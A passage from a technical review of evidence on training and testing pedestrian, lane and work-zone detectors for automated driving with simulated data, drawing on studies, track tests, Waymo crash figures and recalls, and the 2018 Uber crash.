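| Clear | 78.57 | 78.20 | 81.72 | 78.82 |

The generated set closed 62% of the gap at night, 16% in snow, 9% in rain and none in fog. Simple effects did about as well or better in each condition. Shapiro and colleagues emphasise an overall gain of 1.39 points, but the largest improvement was in clear weather, where the network had needed the least improvement.

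The detection results also suggest that generated weather images help partly by making the training data more varied. On real night images, adding generated night images to the clear training images gave an AP of 0.213, while adding generated rain images instead gave 0.218. Training with real night images gave a higher AP of 0.245.

Comparing scores between conditions can also be misleading. The detector trained on all the real weather had an AP of 0.530 in fog and 0.323 in clear weather. It scored higher in fog because the foggy images contained fewer small and difficult objects.

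### Conflicting results for rain and fog

Other studies found that simulated weather helped more. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) describes a generator that adds wet surfaces as well as falling rain. The researchers replaced 9% of the Cityscapes training images with rainy versions and tested two pixel-labelling networks on ACDC's images of real rain. Both networks became more accurate in real rain and lost little accuracy in clear weather.

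*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) reviews earlier work with similar results. Training on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds fog to real street images, improved pixel labelling in real fog. Tremblay and colleagues reported notable gains in object detection in real rain.

The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Pixel-labelling scores depend heavily on large surfaces such as roads and buildings, which remain recognisable in light fog, whereas a distant pedestrian may lose nearly all contrast. Task type cannot explain all of it, because Shapiro and colleagues' pixel-labelling network gained nothing in fog. However, its score there was already 83.5%, which left less room for improvement.

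### People who are partly hidden

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* measured how much pedestrian detection depends on which part of the body is hidden. It tested eight detectors, trained on real images, on 194,909 pedestrians in real images from 31 European cities. Each pedestrian had labels showing whether each of 17 body points, such as the left knee, was visible. The study compared the miss rate when a point was hidden with the rate when it was visible.

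| Hidden part | Average increase in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Hips, knees or ankles | 21.1 points |
| Shoulders, elbows or wrists | 12.2 points |
| Eyes, ears or nose | 4.7 points |

Hidden legs make a large difference compared with the average miss rate of 22.5% for all pedestrians. This matters on ordinary streets because someone stepping out between parked cars often shows only their head and shoulders. The increases for each hidden body part can't be added together, since a car that hides a person's ankles usually hides their knees too.

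The best detector, a version of Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6% of pedestrians overall, and hidden leg joints raised its miss rate by about 6 points. It had trained on several large real datasets before CityPersons, so more varied data may have helped, but its design also differed from the others'.

A simulator can easily put thousands of people behind parked cars. These results show why training on such scenes might help, but not whether it does, because none of the eight detectors was trained on them. ConDA's 10% miss rate doesn't show this either, because it covers only people who were at least 65% visible.

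### Children

In Li and colleagues' study, the most accurate detectors had the widest relative gap between miss rates for adults and children. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, a rate five times as high. At night, the eight detectors missed an average of 63.2% of children, although this figure is less certain because the main night dataset contained only 68 children.

Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. Their test covered only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them. With the Cityscapes camera, an adult appears that tall up to about 77 metres away, but a child 1.1 metres tall does so only up to 50 metres. The test therefore excluded children at distances where it still counted adults, yet the detectors missed more of the children than of the adults.

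Simulation could make up for the scarcity of children in real data, but simulated datasets can leave them out too, as Chen and Kuo's largely did. SMIRK's developers tested it on simulated children, so the results don't show how it would perform on real ones.

### Wheelchair users and unusual postures

Vehicle fleets rarely record pedestrians who use mobility aids, so Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *X-World*, built a simulator that includes pedestrians with various aids. *X-World* also includes a test on real recordings of people with disabilities. Tests like this are needed to tell whether the simulated pedestrians help.

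Results from the same research group suggest that the problem is serious. Ohn-Bar (2023) reported in *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* that leading perception models failed on people with mobility aids, and that entries in the group's competition had reached only 8% on canes. That score may measure how well a model finds the cane rather than the person holding it, so it is not a reliable measure of how often models miss pedestrians.

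*WheelPose* (2024) reports that training on simulated wheelchair users helped a network locate real wheelchair users' joints. In its examples of errors on real photographs, an existing network placed one person's shin on the wheel of the chair and failed to detect a wheelchair dancer at all. The improvement is encouraging, but a driving detector must first find the person, often from much farther away and in traffic.

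Even common postures affect detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found that detectors missed people with straight legs held together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with bent or separated legs. People standing still at a crossing often have their legs together. The detectors also missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the car and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. Someone crossing the road is usually seen from the side. These differences remained among people more than 110 pixels tall, so distance alone does not explain them.

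The study did not measure detection of crouching people separately. It put anyone with a bent knee in the same group as people walking, so a detector could miss every crouching person without much effect on that group's score.

### Worn and conflicting lane markings

Lane detectors have a similar problem when the paint is faint or the road has two sets of lines. On CULane's roads with no visible line, adapting a detector trained on TuSimple closed only about a tenth of the gap between it and one trained on CULane. Both datasets contain real images, so this result is about lane detectors in general rather than training on simulated data.

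Work zones add new lines and may leave the old ones in place. According to *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026), temporary lines are yellow in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, yellow or orange in China, and white or yellow in the United States. A detector that learned in Germany to let yellow lines override white ones could follow the wrong line in the United States. The paper's simulator can change the colours to match each region, but the experiments test object detection and path planning, not lane detection.

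### Highway work zones

*WorkIng* directly tests whether simulated rare scenes help on real roads. Xie and colleagues drove 32 km, by day and night, on a route through one 6–7 km stretch of German motorway under construction. People then labelled more than 12,000 recorded moments with 3D boxes around vehicles, barriers and pedestrians. The team also built work zones in the CARLA simulator, using six road layouts and more than 100 models of objects such as signs, cones and barriers.

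They trained three types of 3D detector on different combinations of data and tested them all on the real work zone. The ordinary-road data came from DrivIng, a real dataset recorded with a similar set of sensors. These are the mean AP scores:

| Training data | LiDAR, day | LiDAR, night | Cameras, day | Cameras, night | Both, day | Both, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA only | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
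| Real ordinary roads | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Real work zone | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Both real sets | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Both real sets and CARLA | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The camera detector failed almost completely when trained only on simulated data from CARLA. The test gives no credit for detecting a lorry but placing it far from its true position, so the detector may have detected more objects than its score suggests. Real data from ordinary roads also transferred poorly, so simulation was not the only source of difficulty.

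Adding CARLA data to the real data improved all six results by 0.01 to 0.06. The smallest gains are uncertain because the test used only a tenth of the recording, in short stretches of the same road that supplied the real training data. The comparison also doesn't show whether the simulated work zones themselves helped or whether any additional CARLA scenes would have.

The results provide little evidence about road workers, because the whole recording contains only 53 pedestrians by day and two at night. The team left pedestrians out of the night scores. Detectors trained only on real work-zone data had a daytime pedestrian AP of 0.71 with LiDAR but only 0.12 with cameras.

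A separate test measured how well networks outlined objects such as cones and signs in real photographs of American work zones. Adding the CARLA images to real training images raised the AP of one network from 0.302 to 0.356 and of another from 0.380 to 0.432. For objects that looked large in the image, however, AP fell from 0.426 to 0.394 and from 0.513 to 0.475. Nearby objects tend to look large, so performance may have worsened where the car has least time to react, even though average AP rose.

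Xie and colleagues also trained two systems that plan the car's path. They counted how often the planned path would run into a labelled vehicle, person, barrier or cone within the next two seconds:

| Training data | UniAD, day | UniAD, night | VAD, day | VAD, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA only | 6.98% | 5.51% | 6.78% | 5.82% |
| Real work zone | 2.14% | 2.19% | 1.87% | 2.16% |
| Real work zone and CARLA | 1.17% | 1.65% | 1.09% | 1.78% |

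Adding CARLA reduced this collision rate by 18 to 45%. The benefit was larger by day than at night for both systems. But the rates come from comparing planned paths with a recording. The planner never controlled the car, so it could not correct a bad plan a moment later or make the situation worse by following it.

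## Can a test in simulation predict how a detector behaves on the road?

Engineers also use simulators to test trained detectors. These tests can find failures worth checking with a real car, but passing one is weak evidence that a detector will work on the road. When researchers ran a small car on matching real and simulated tracks, the simulation missed some real failures and produced others that did not happen on the real track.

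### False confidence and false alarms

A simulated test gives false confidence when a system passes it but would fail in reality, and a false alarm when the system fails it but would pass in reality. Both terms come from *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026). This kind of false alarm differs from a detector's false alarm, which is a box with no pedestrian in it. False confidence is usually more dangerous because a real fault stays in the car. A false alarm wastes engineers' time and may lead them to change a detector that was working.

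To measure these errors, engineers have to run the same tests in both settings. Here are invented results for 200 matched tests of a braking system:

| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 180 | 8 |
| Fails in simulation | 6 | 6 |

The simulator predicted only 6 of the system's 14 real failures, and half of the failures it predicted were false alarms. It still looks accurate on average, with the system failing 6% of simulated tests and 7% of real ones, because the missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for collections of paired tests that report all four numbers, with separate results for tests that a system narrowly passes or fails, where a small inaccuracy can change the outcome.

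### Fixed images and closed loops

The simplest test replays a fixed series of images and scores the detector's output. In a closed-loop test, the software drives the car, and the car's movement changes the next camera image. Suppose a lane detector places a line 30 cm too far to the left. The car drifts left, and the next image shows the road from a position that isn't in the recording. The error may then grow, or the new view may correct it, but a replay cannot show either outcome.

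Replays also give every miss the same weight. At 15 metres per second and ten images a second, a car whose detector finds a pedestrian five images late loses 7.5 metres of braking distance. That may be harmless if the person is 80 metres away and fatal if they are 20 metres away, but a replay counts five misses in both cases. It can also count a useful detection as an error. In SMIRK's tests, this happened with some boxes around distant children because they overlapped the true boxes too little, although braking for those children would have been right.

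A replay can use real photographs, but a closed-loop test needs an image for every position the car might reach, so it usually relies on simulated ones. Engineers therefore often have to choose between testing on real images and seeing how the detector's output affects the car's movement.

### SMIRK: trained and tested in the same simulator

Borg and colleagues ran both kinds of test on SMIRK, their pedestrian emergency braking system, in Pro-SiVIC, the simulator that had also produced the training images. They designed SMIRK for single-lane country roads with clear markings and a top speed of 70 km/h. The only pedestrian stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

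Pro-SiVIC offered eight human models. The team used three for training, two for tests during development and three for the final test: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not worked on the detector ran the final test on 208,884 images.

SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar objects raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. The filter is a network that compresses the part of the image around each detection and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar objects well, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike the training data, and the system rejects the detection. The filter removed every false detection of a basic shape, such as a pyramid, but it also rejected some people.

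In the published counts, 92% of the added misses were of the construction worker. If the three people appeared equally often at close range, the system missed the worker in about 9% of images within 50 metres. That would exceed the project's limit of 7%, although the average for all three people met it. The filter could not distinguish an unfamiliar person from an unfamiliar object.

This problem had not appeared in tests during development. Those tests used two people, and the filter added only 21 misses in about 135,000 images of them. The first simulated test therefore did not predict the result of a second one in the same simulator, with the same roads and weather.

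The detector also did worse on people who were only partly visible, with a recall of 0.84 without the filter and 0.78 with it. The edge of the image cut these people off as they entered or left the camera's view, although Borg and colleagues call them occluded. The simulated road had no parked cars, so the test did not measure how well the detector finds a person stepping out from behind one.

For the closed-loop tests, the team varied the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction and starting position, as well as the car's speed. The team ran 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations, chosen so that every pair of settings occurred together at least once. The tests could easily have missed a failure that required three particular settings together.

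SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios, but the car still hit two people. One was the running pedestrian described earlier. The other started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. SMIRK braked in time in all four scenarios with the construction worker, so the closed-loop tests did not reveal the weakness that the fixed images had exposed.

In another 13 scenarios, a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid was on a collision course with the car, and SMIRK never braked. This is weak evidence that it would ignore harmless objects on a real road, because its negative examples, meaning everything in its training images except people, were almost entirely road, grass and sky. Only about 2% of the training and validation images had no pedestrian, and about one in 430 contained a cylinder. Borg and colleagues note that little changed between scenes except the clouds.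 They consider it an open question how to specify suitable negative examples for simulated data.

The radar was also simplified. Every person reflected radar in the same way, and every basic shape reflected it as a sphere would. The team says that more detailed radar models might have changed the results.

None of these results show how the detector would behave on a real road, because the training and test images came from the same simulator and had no domain gap between them. If the detector had learned a shortcut that works only in simulation, the test would not have revealed it. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and that they have not systematically analysed how their safety argument would carry over to one.

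### The same drives, real and simulated

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested a small car on indoor tracks and in simulation. They built a simulated copy of the car and the tracks, and placed obstacles in the same positions on the real and simulated tracks.

They tested two driving systems. One was a single network, trained on 50 real laps of the first track, that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and a separate program to plan a path around them.

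Each system drove in up to four kinds of test. Two were fully real and fully simulated. In the third, a real car moved around the track while the simulator supplied all its sensor data. In the fourth, called mixed reality, the car used its real sensors and the simulator added obstacles to their data. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the road:

| System and track | Fully real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
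|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, difficult layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

On an easier layout, neither system failed in any kind of test.

The fully simulated test gave a false alarm in the first row and false confidence in the second and third. It made the same camera system look worse than it was on one track and better than it was on the other, so an engineer could not correct the results just by requiring a higher score in simulation.

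In the other tests on the difficult layout, the camera system also failed when a real car received simulated images, but not when it received real images with added obstacles. The simulated images must therefore have caused the false alarm, probably because the network had been trained only on real ones. SMIRK's detector, by contrast, had been trained on simulated images, so a simulated test was likely to overstate its performance.

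In the second room, the floor and background were new to the camera system. The team thinks the simulator's unchanging visuals hid this difference.

To explain the depth-sensor failures, the researchers gave the planning program the true positions of the obstacles. With this information, neither the real nor the simulated car failed in eight runs. Errors in sensing had caused the real failures, and the simulated sensor was too clean to reproduce them. The simulated car's turning radius was also 45% too small on left turns, but this error did not change the outcome when the program had the obstacles' true positions.

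Failure counts can also hide differences in where the failures happen. When the real car received simulated depth data, it hit a different obstacle and left the track in a different place than it did with real sensors.

Mixed reality matched the real results best, but most of its sensor data was real. In a test of a pedestrian detector, the added object would be a simulated person, whose realism is in doubt. The simulator also placed some objects poorly. With two obstacles 1.6 metres away, the added obstacles overlapped the real ones with an average IoU of 0.29.

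The experiment was small, with three to eight runs in each case, and the simulator was not fully photorealistic. The researchers expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though not necessarily to the same degree. They did not test a pedestrian detector.

### Pedestrian detectors on real and simulated streets

Parallel Domain's *Protecting our Most Vulnerable* (2025) does test pedestrian detectors, but its real and simulated scenes are not matched pairs. Parallel Domain sells the simulator it was evaluating. The company took three ready-made detectors and ran them on 245 real frames from Waymo's public dataset and 30 frames from eight simulated locations. It measured the gap between the two as the average difference in three scores, ignoring whether each score went up or down:

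| Detector | Average gap | Change in AP for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| DINO R50 | 0.10 | −0.098 |
| GLIP | 0.07 | −0.014 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.03 | +0.029 |

Parallel Domain's results only partly support its conclusion that its simulated data can serve as a reliable proxy for real-world tests. The comparison ignores the direction of each difference, so it doesn't distinguish cases where simulation overstated a detector's performance from cases where it understated it. The company also reports that the detectors tended to have higher recall on the simulated frames, so the simulated test would have made them look safer than the real one did.

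The simulated scenes may have been easier, since they contained no other traffic and the nearest pedestrian was 15 to 30 metres away. Parallel Domain acknowledges that differences between the two sets of scenes probably explain some of the gap, and says it is working on a paired comparison. This would place people of the same size in the same positions and light in both sets, and check whether the detector missed the same ones.

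### What studies of the gap measure

Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) show that researchers seldom trace a simulation error through to its effect on safety. They searched 4,195 publications and classified 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulated and real tests of driving systems. They grouped the measurements into four categories: sensor and perception software output, driving system behavior, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions.

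Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one family. Nine of these used at least three, and three used all four. A study can reasonably use one family if it makes a narrow claim, for example that simulated LiDAR points resemble real ones. But that result doesn't show that a car would brake at the same moment in simulation and in reality. More realistic images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can determine whether it stops in time for a pedestrian. A study that measures both the images and the collisions may not show that one affected the other.

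Of the 235 studies, only three tested a lane detector, and only three tested a system that detects pedestrians or cyclists and warns the driver. Direct comparisons with reality appeared in 132 studies, but many of these compared sensor data or vehicle movement rather than the outcome of a safety test.

### Finding failures and ranking detectors

A simulator too unreliable to be used for approving a detector can still help engineers find the detector's faults. In the invented example of 200 tests, 12 failed in simulation. Engineers who repeated those 12 on a track would confirm six real failures, whereas they would expect to find fewer than one by repeating 12 tests chosen at random from the 200. The simulator therefore makes the search about seven times as productive, even though half of the simulated failures are false alarms. The other eight real failures would still go unnoticed, because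 the detector passed those tests in simulation and engineers would have no reason to repeat them.

Companies use simulation in much this way, according to interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *In the Driver's Seat*). The companies use it to run large numbers of tests and to test rare or dangerous situations. They then test real sensors and vehicles on closed tracks, and on public roads they encounter situations that nobody had simulated. Engineers often return to simulation when the software changes or they discover a new scenario. Seven of the nine were existing contacts of the researchers, so their views may not represent the industry.

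Interviewees judged a simulator by the purpose of the test. A simulator good enough for testing path planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because light, shadows and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. Some also warned that AI-generated scenarios can be unrealistic, which would add to the false alarms.

Engineers can also use simulated tests to rank detectors, but the ranking may not hold on the road if simulation changes detectors' scores by different amounts. In Parallel Domain's results, moving from real to simulated frames changed the AP of DINO R50 and YOLOv8 in opposite directions, shifting the difference between them by 0.127. If the detector whose AP fell had led by less than that on real frames, the ranking would have reversed.

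Simulated tests should be better at ranking two versions of one detector that differ only slightly, because the simulator's errors are more likely to affect both versions equally. The ranking becomes unreliable if one version has trained on more images from the same simulator. In Tan and colleagues' event-camera experiment, for example, the detector that did best on real recordings came last on a validation set that was almost half simulated.

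The detector tested in the simulator may also differ from the one in the car. One practitioner told Song and colleagues that a network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on a vehicle's smaller computer. The companies therefore repeat the simulated tests on the converted version, because the earlier tests ran a different program.

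## What do track tests and road records show?

New cars brake for pedestrians at night far more often than 2019 models did, but some still fail to brake when the person wears reflective clothing. Waymo's robotaxis injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would over the same distance. Both results reflect the performance of whole vehicles, including their other sensors, brakes and braking software, so they provide little evidence about the detector's training data.

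### Braking for a dummy by day and night

The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes tests of four cars on a closed track. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed the road at walking pace. At night the cars used low-beam headlights and the track had no street lighting. When a car gave a warning, the driver lifted off the accelerator but did not brake.

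AAA ran each test five times with the dummy in ordinary clothes and five times with it in the fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers that road workers wear. The table shows how many times each car avoided the dummy:

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, reflective clothes | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, reflective clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
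| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All cars, out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

In 2019, AAA ran the same night test with earlier versions of these models and the dummy in ordinary clothes. The cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs and never gave a warning, so avoiding it in 12 of 20 runs is a large improvement. But five runs per car are too few to show that a car is reliable. A car that avoided the dummy only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of avoiding it five times in a row.

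The timing of each warning helps to distinguish faults in detection from faults in the decision to brake. By day, the Accord warned its driver when the dummy was 17 to 18 metres away. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, it warned at 7 to 11 metres in three runs and not at all in the other two. A car at 40 km/h needs at least 6 metres to stop even with very hard braking, so late detection probably caused these failures. At night the Accord never reacted to the dummy in reflective clothes, although it had reacted every time by day.

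The Tesla had a different problem. By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, it warned its driver at 24 to 27 metres in all five runs but never braked automatically. In three runs, when the driver lifted off the accelerator, the car slowed enough to miss the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres. In the other two, it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. The warnings show that the car had detected something in its path, so the fault was probably in how the software decides when to brake. The software may instead require a more confident detection to brake than to warn.

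The distance at which a car starts braking does not alone determine the outcome. In two of the Malibu's night runs, the brakes came on just under 9 metres from the dummy. The car missed it by 1.2 metres in one run, but braked less hard in the other and hit it at 35 km/h. AAA does not explain the difference.

### Reflective clothing and street lighting

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, has examined clothing in more detail. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from 2023 at a pedestrian crossing at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

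The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs, but the rate varied widely by model. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 runs, while the Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%.

Reflective clothing sometimes improved braking and sometimes worsened it. With low beams and no street lighting, the Mazda slowed by an average of 30% before reaching a dummy in black and 53% before reaching one in a reflective jacket. Under the brightest street lighting, however, it slowed by 84% for the dummy in black and only 62% for the one in the jacket. The Honda never slowed for the dummy in the jacket.

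The reflective strips had the worst effect. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them under any lighting, although the strips help human drivers, who readily recognise the pattern of moving limbs. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person, which would make this a detection fault. AAA's later test of a different Honda also found no response to reflective clothing at night, so a fault in one particular car is a less likely explanation.

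These failures suggest that a simulator would need to reproduce the way reflective material sends headlight beams back towards the car. The camera may then record bright bars on a nearly invisible body. Adding more coats to a simulator cannot produce such an image if they all have an ordinary fabric surface.

Kidd and Spivey warn that carmakers may design their software too narrowly around the standard test dummies. A detector could then do well on the track but worse on real people, which is another kind of domain gap.

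Speed and headlights matter too. In a 2022 IIHS night test, more than half of 23 cars failed to detect the dummy or slowed too late, according to Fortune (2022). IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that most cars rated "advanced", one level below the top, avoided a dummy crossing the road at test speeds up to 40 km/h with high beams on. Most of these cars struggled with low beams, and none driving at 60 km/h avoided a dummy walking along the road. Neither AAA's 2025 test nor Kidd and Spivey's went above 40 km/h.

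### Pedestrian crashes on dark roads

In a 2022 study cited by Kidd and Spivey, Cicchino found that cars with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians had a 27% lower rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes. The study found no such benefit at night on unlit roads, where a pedestrian faces the greatest risk of being killed. According to figures quoted by AAA, about 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, on lit and unlit roads combined.

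The cars in Cicchino's study were older than those in AAA's latest test, so newer systems may do better in the dark. A track test can't establish that, because the dummy always crosses a dry, empty road at a right angle and the driver never swerves or brakes.

### How often do robotaxis injure pedestrians?

Robotaxis provide a more direct record because no driver is there to correct the software's mistakes. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo counts seven crashes over that distance in which a pedestrian was injured, whoever was at fault. It estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes, so its count is 93% lower. Seven is a small number, but the reduction is still about 85% after allowing generously for chance.

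The estimate of 93 depends on several assumptions. Waymo starts with police records from the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the estimate for human drivers would be about 63 such crashes, and Waymo's count would be 89% lower than that.

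In an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the US government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Across 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'.

That result covers all types of crashes. Only one of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes to 69% more, so the IIHS study alone can't show that Waymo is safer for pedestrians.

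The two comparisons also use very different human crash rates. Waymo's estimate implies 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 0.08 police-reported pedestrian crashes per million miles. Part of the difference is reasonable, because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for driving in riskier districts, while the IIHS rate is an average over whole urban areas. Applying the IIHS rate to Waymo's 271.3 million miles would give about 23 expected crashes instead of 93. Waymo's seven crashes would then be about 70% fewer than expected. This is rough because the years and the mix of cities differ, but it suggests that the reduction is real but its exact size is uncertain.

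Almost half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk, which biases some of the other injury figures. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. The pedestrian figures should be largely free of this bias, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian as easily as an occupied one.

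Waymo's record provides less evidence about rare conditions. Its figures don't compare pedestrian injuries by day and night, because the available data on human mileage are annual averages. The cities it covers get little snow. The result applies only to Waymo, since other robotaxi companies publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

### The 2018 Uber crash

An official investigation can explain why a car failed, which a crash rate does not. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crossing. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the automated system was driving while an operator sat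 at the wheel.

The car had radar, LiDAR and a camera, and it detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, the system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system's label for her kept changing and that it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

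The first fault was in perception. The sensors detected the pedestrian early, but the software failed to work out what she was and where she was going. The second was that Uber had not designed the system's braking to avoid an imminent collision, according to KPBS (2019). The operator, who was the last safeguard, also failed because she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone.

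Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. If Uber is right, the original sensors had supplied enough information to avoid the crash.

### Waymo's 2026 recalls

In 2026 Waymo recalled almost its entire driverless fleet twice because of faults that appeared in unusual road conditions. Companies must describe such faults to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the recall documents contain Waymo's own account.

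The first recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* places the event in San Antonio. The car detected water that was possibly too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on.

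This was mainly a fault in the decision, because the car had detected the hazard and should have stopped. Perception may have contributed if the car could detect the water but not its depth. Waymo's immediate remedy was to narrow the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may drive. The company changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding is a risk. This remedy did not involve a better detector.

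The second recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles whose software could let them drive at speed into freeway work zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that in Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs that closed a ramp. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs, which makes this a perception fault.

Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area nevertheless drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributes these events to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". It is unclear from this explanation how many of the seven cars failed to detect the work zone and how many detected it but responded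 wrongly.

The remedy addressed both possibilities. New software improved recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

These events also show a risk that is less common with human drivers. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a situation that causes one to make a mistake can cause several to make it on the same day. This happened to five cars in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. A fleet can therefore have a very good average record and still fail repeatedly at one road closure that its software handles badly.

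### Did simulated data help or hurt?

These results don't show whether simulated training data helped or hurt detection, because companies seldom disclose how much of it they used for a detector on the road, or how they adapted it. AAA recorded each test car's mileage, weight and tyre tread, but not the data used to train its detector. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in both NHTSA recall reports.

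We can't tell from Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries how much simulated pedestrians contributed to it, if at all. Waymo's LiDAR and radar may also make up for mistakes by its camera software. A missed pedestrian doesn't prove that simulated data was at fault either, since detectors trained on real images missed 44% of the children in tests by Li and colleagues.

More driving would be a very slow way to find out whether simulated training data reduces pedestrian injuries. Suppose Waymo ran two versions of its software, one trained with simulated pedestrians and one without, and the simulated data halved pedestrian injuries. At the present rate of one pedestrian-injury crash per 39 million miles, each version would have to drive roughly 1.9 billion miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two versions' combined distance would be about 14 times as far as Waymo's cars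 have driven without a driver.

Better crash reports would at least separate detection faults from decision faults. Companies write the descriptions in the current reports themselves, and Jang found that these can be misleading. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model that Jang used to read the descriptions identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Of 112 descriptions of crashes in which an airbag went off, at least 20 didn't mention the airbag.

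A company could instead publish a timeline for each serious crash, showing when each sensor first detected the person, how the software classified them and when it decided to brake. The NTSB put together such a timeline for the Uber crash. Teoh and colleagues also want companies to report their mileage by month, place and type of operation, which would allow fair comparisons between fleets.

To judge adaptation itself, outsiders would need to know how many of a detector's training examples came from simulation, what kinds of people and road conditions those examples showed, and how the company adapted them. They would also need results for the same detector trained without the simulated data, with both versions tested on the same labelled real images and miss rates reported separately for cases such as children, reflective clothing at night and closed lanes. The share of simulated data alone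 would not be enough, because a detector trained on 90% simulated images might have learned nearly everything useful from the other 10%.

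## What would it take to justify a claim that such a detector is safe?

To show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, engineers need about three million real encounters without a miss. Simulated tests can reduce this number only if engineers have good evidence that the detector fails in simulation in the same situations as on real roads. The main standards and regulations require a documented safety argument or a set of track tests, and none sets a maximum miss rate for a detector.

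### Three million encounters

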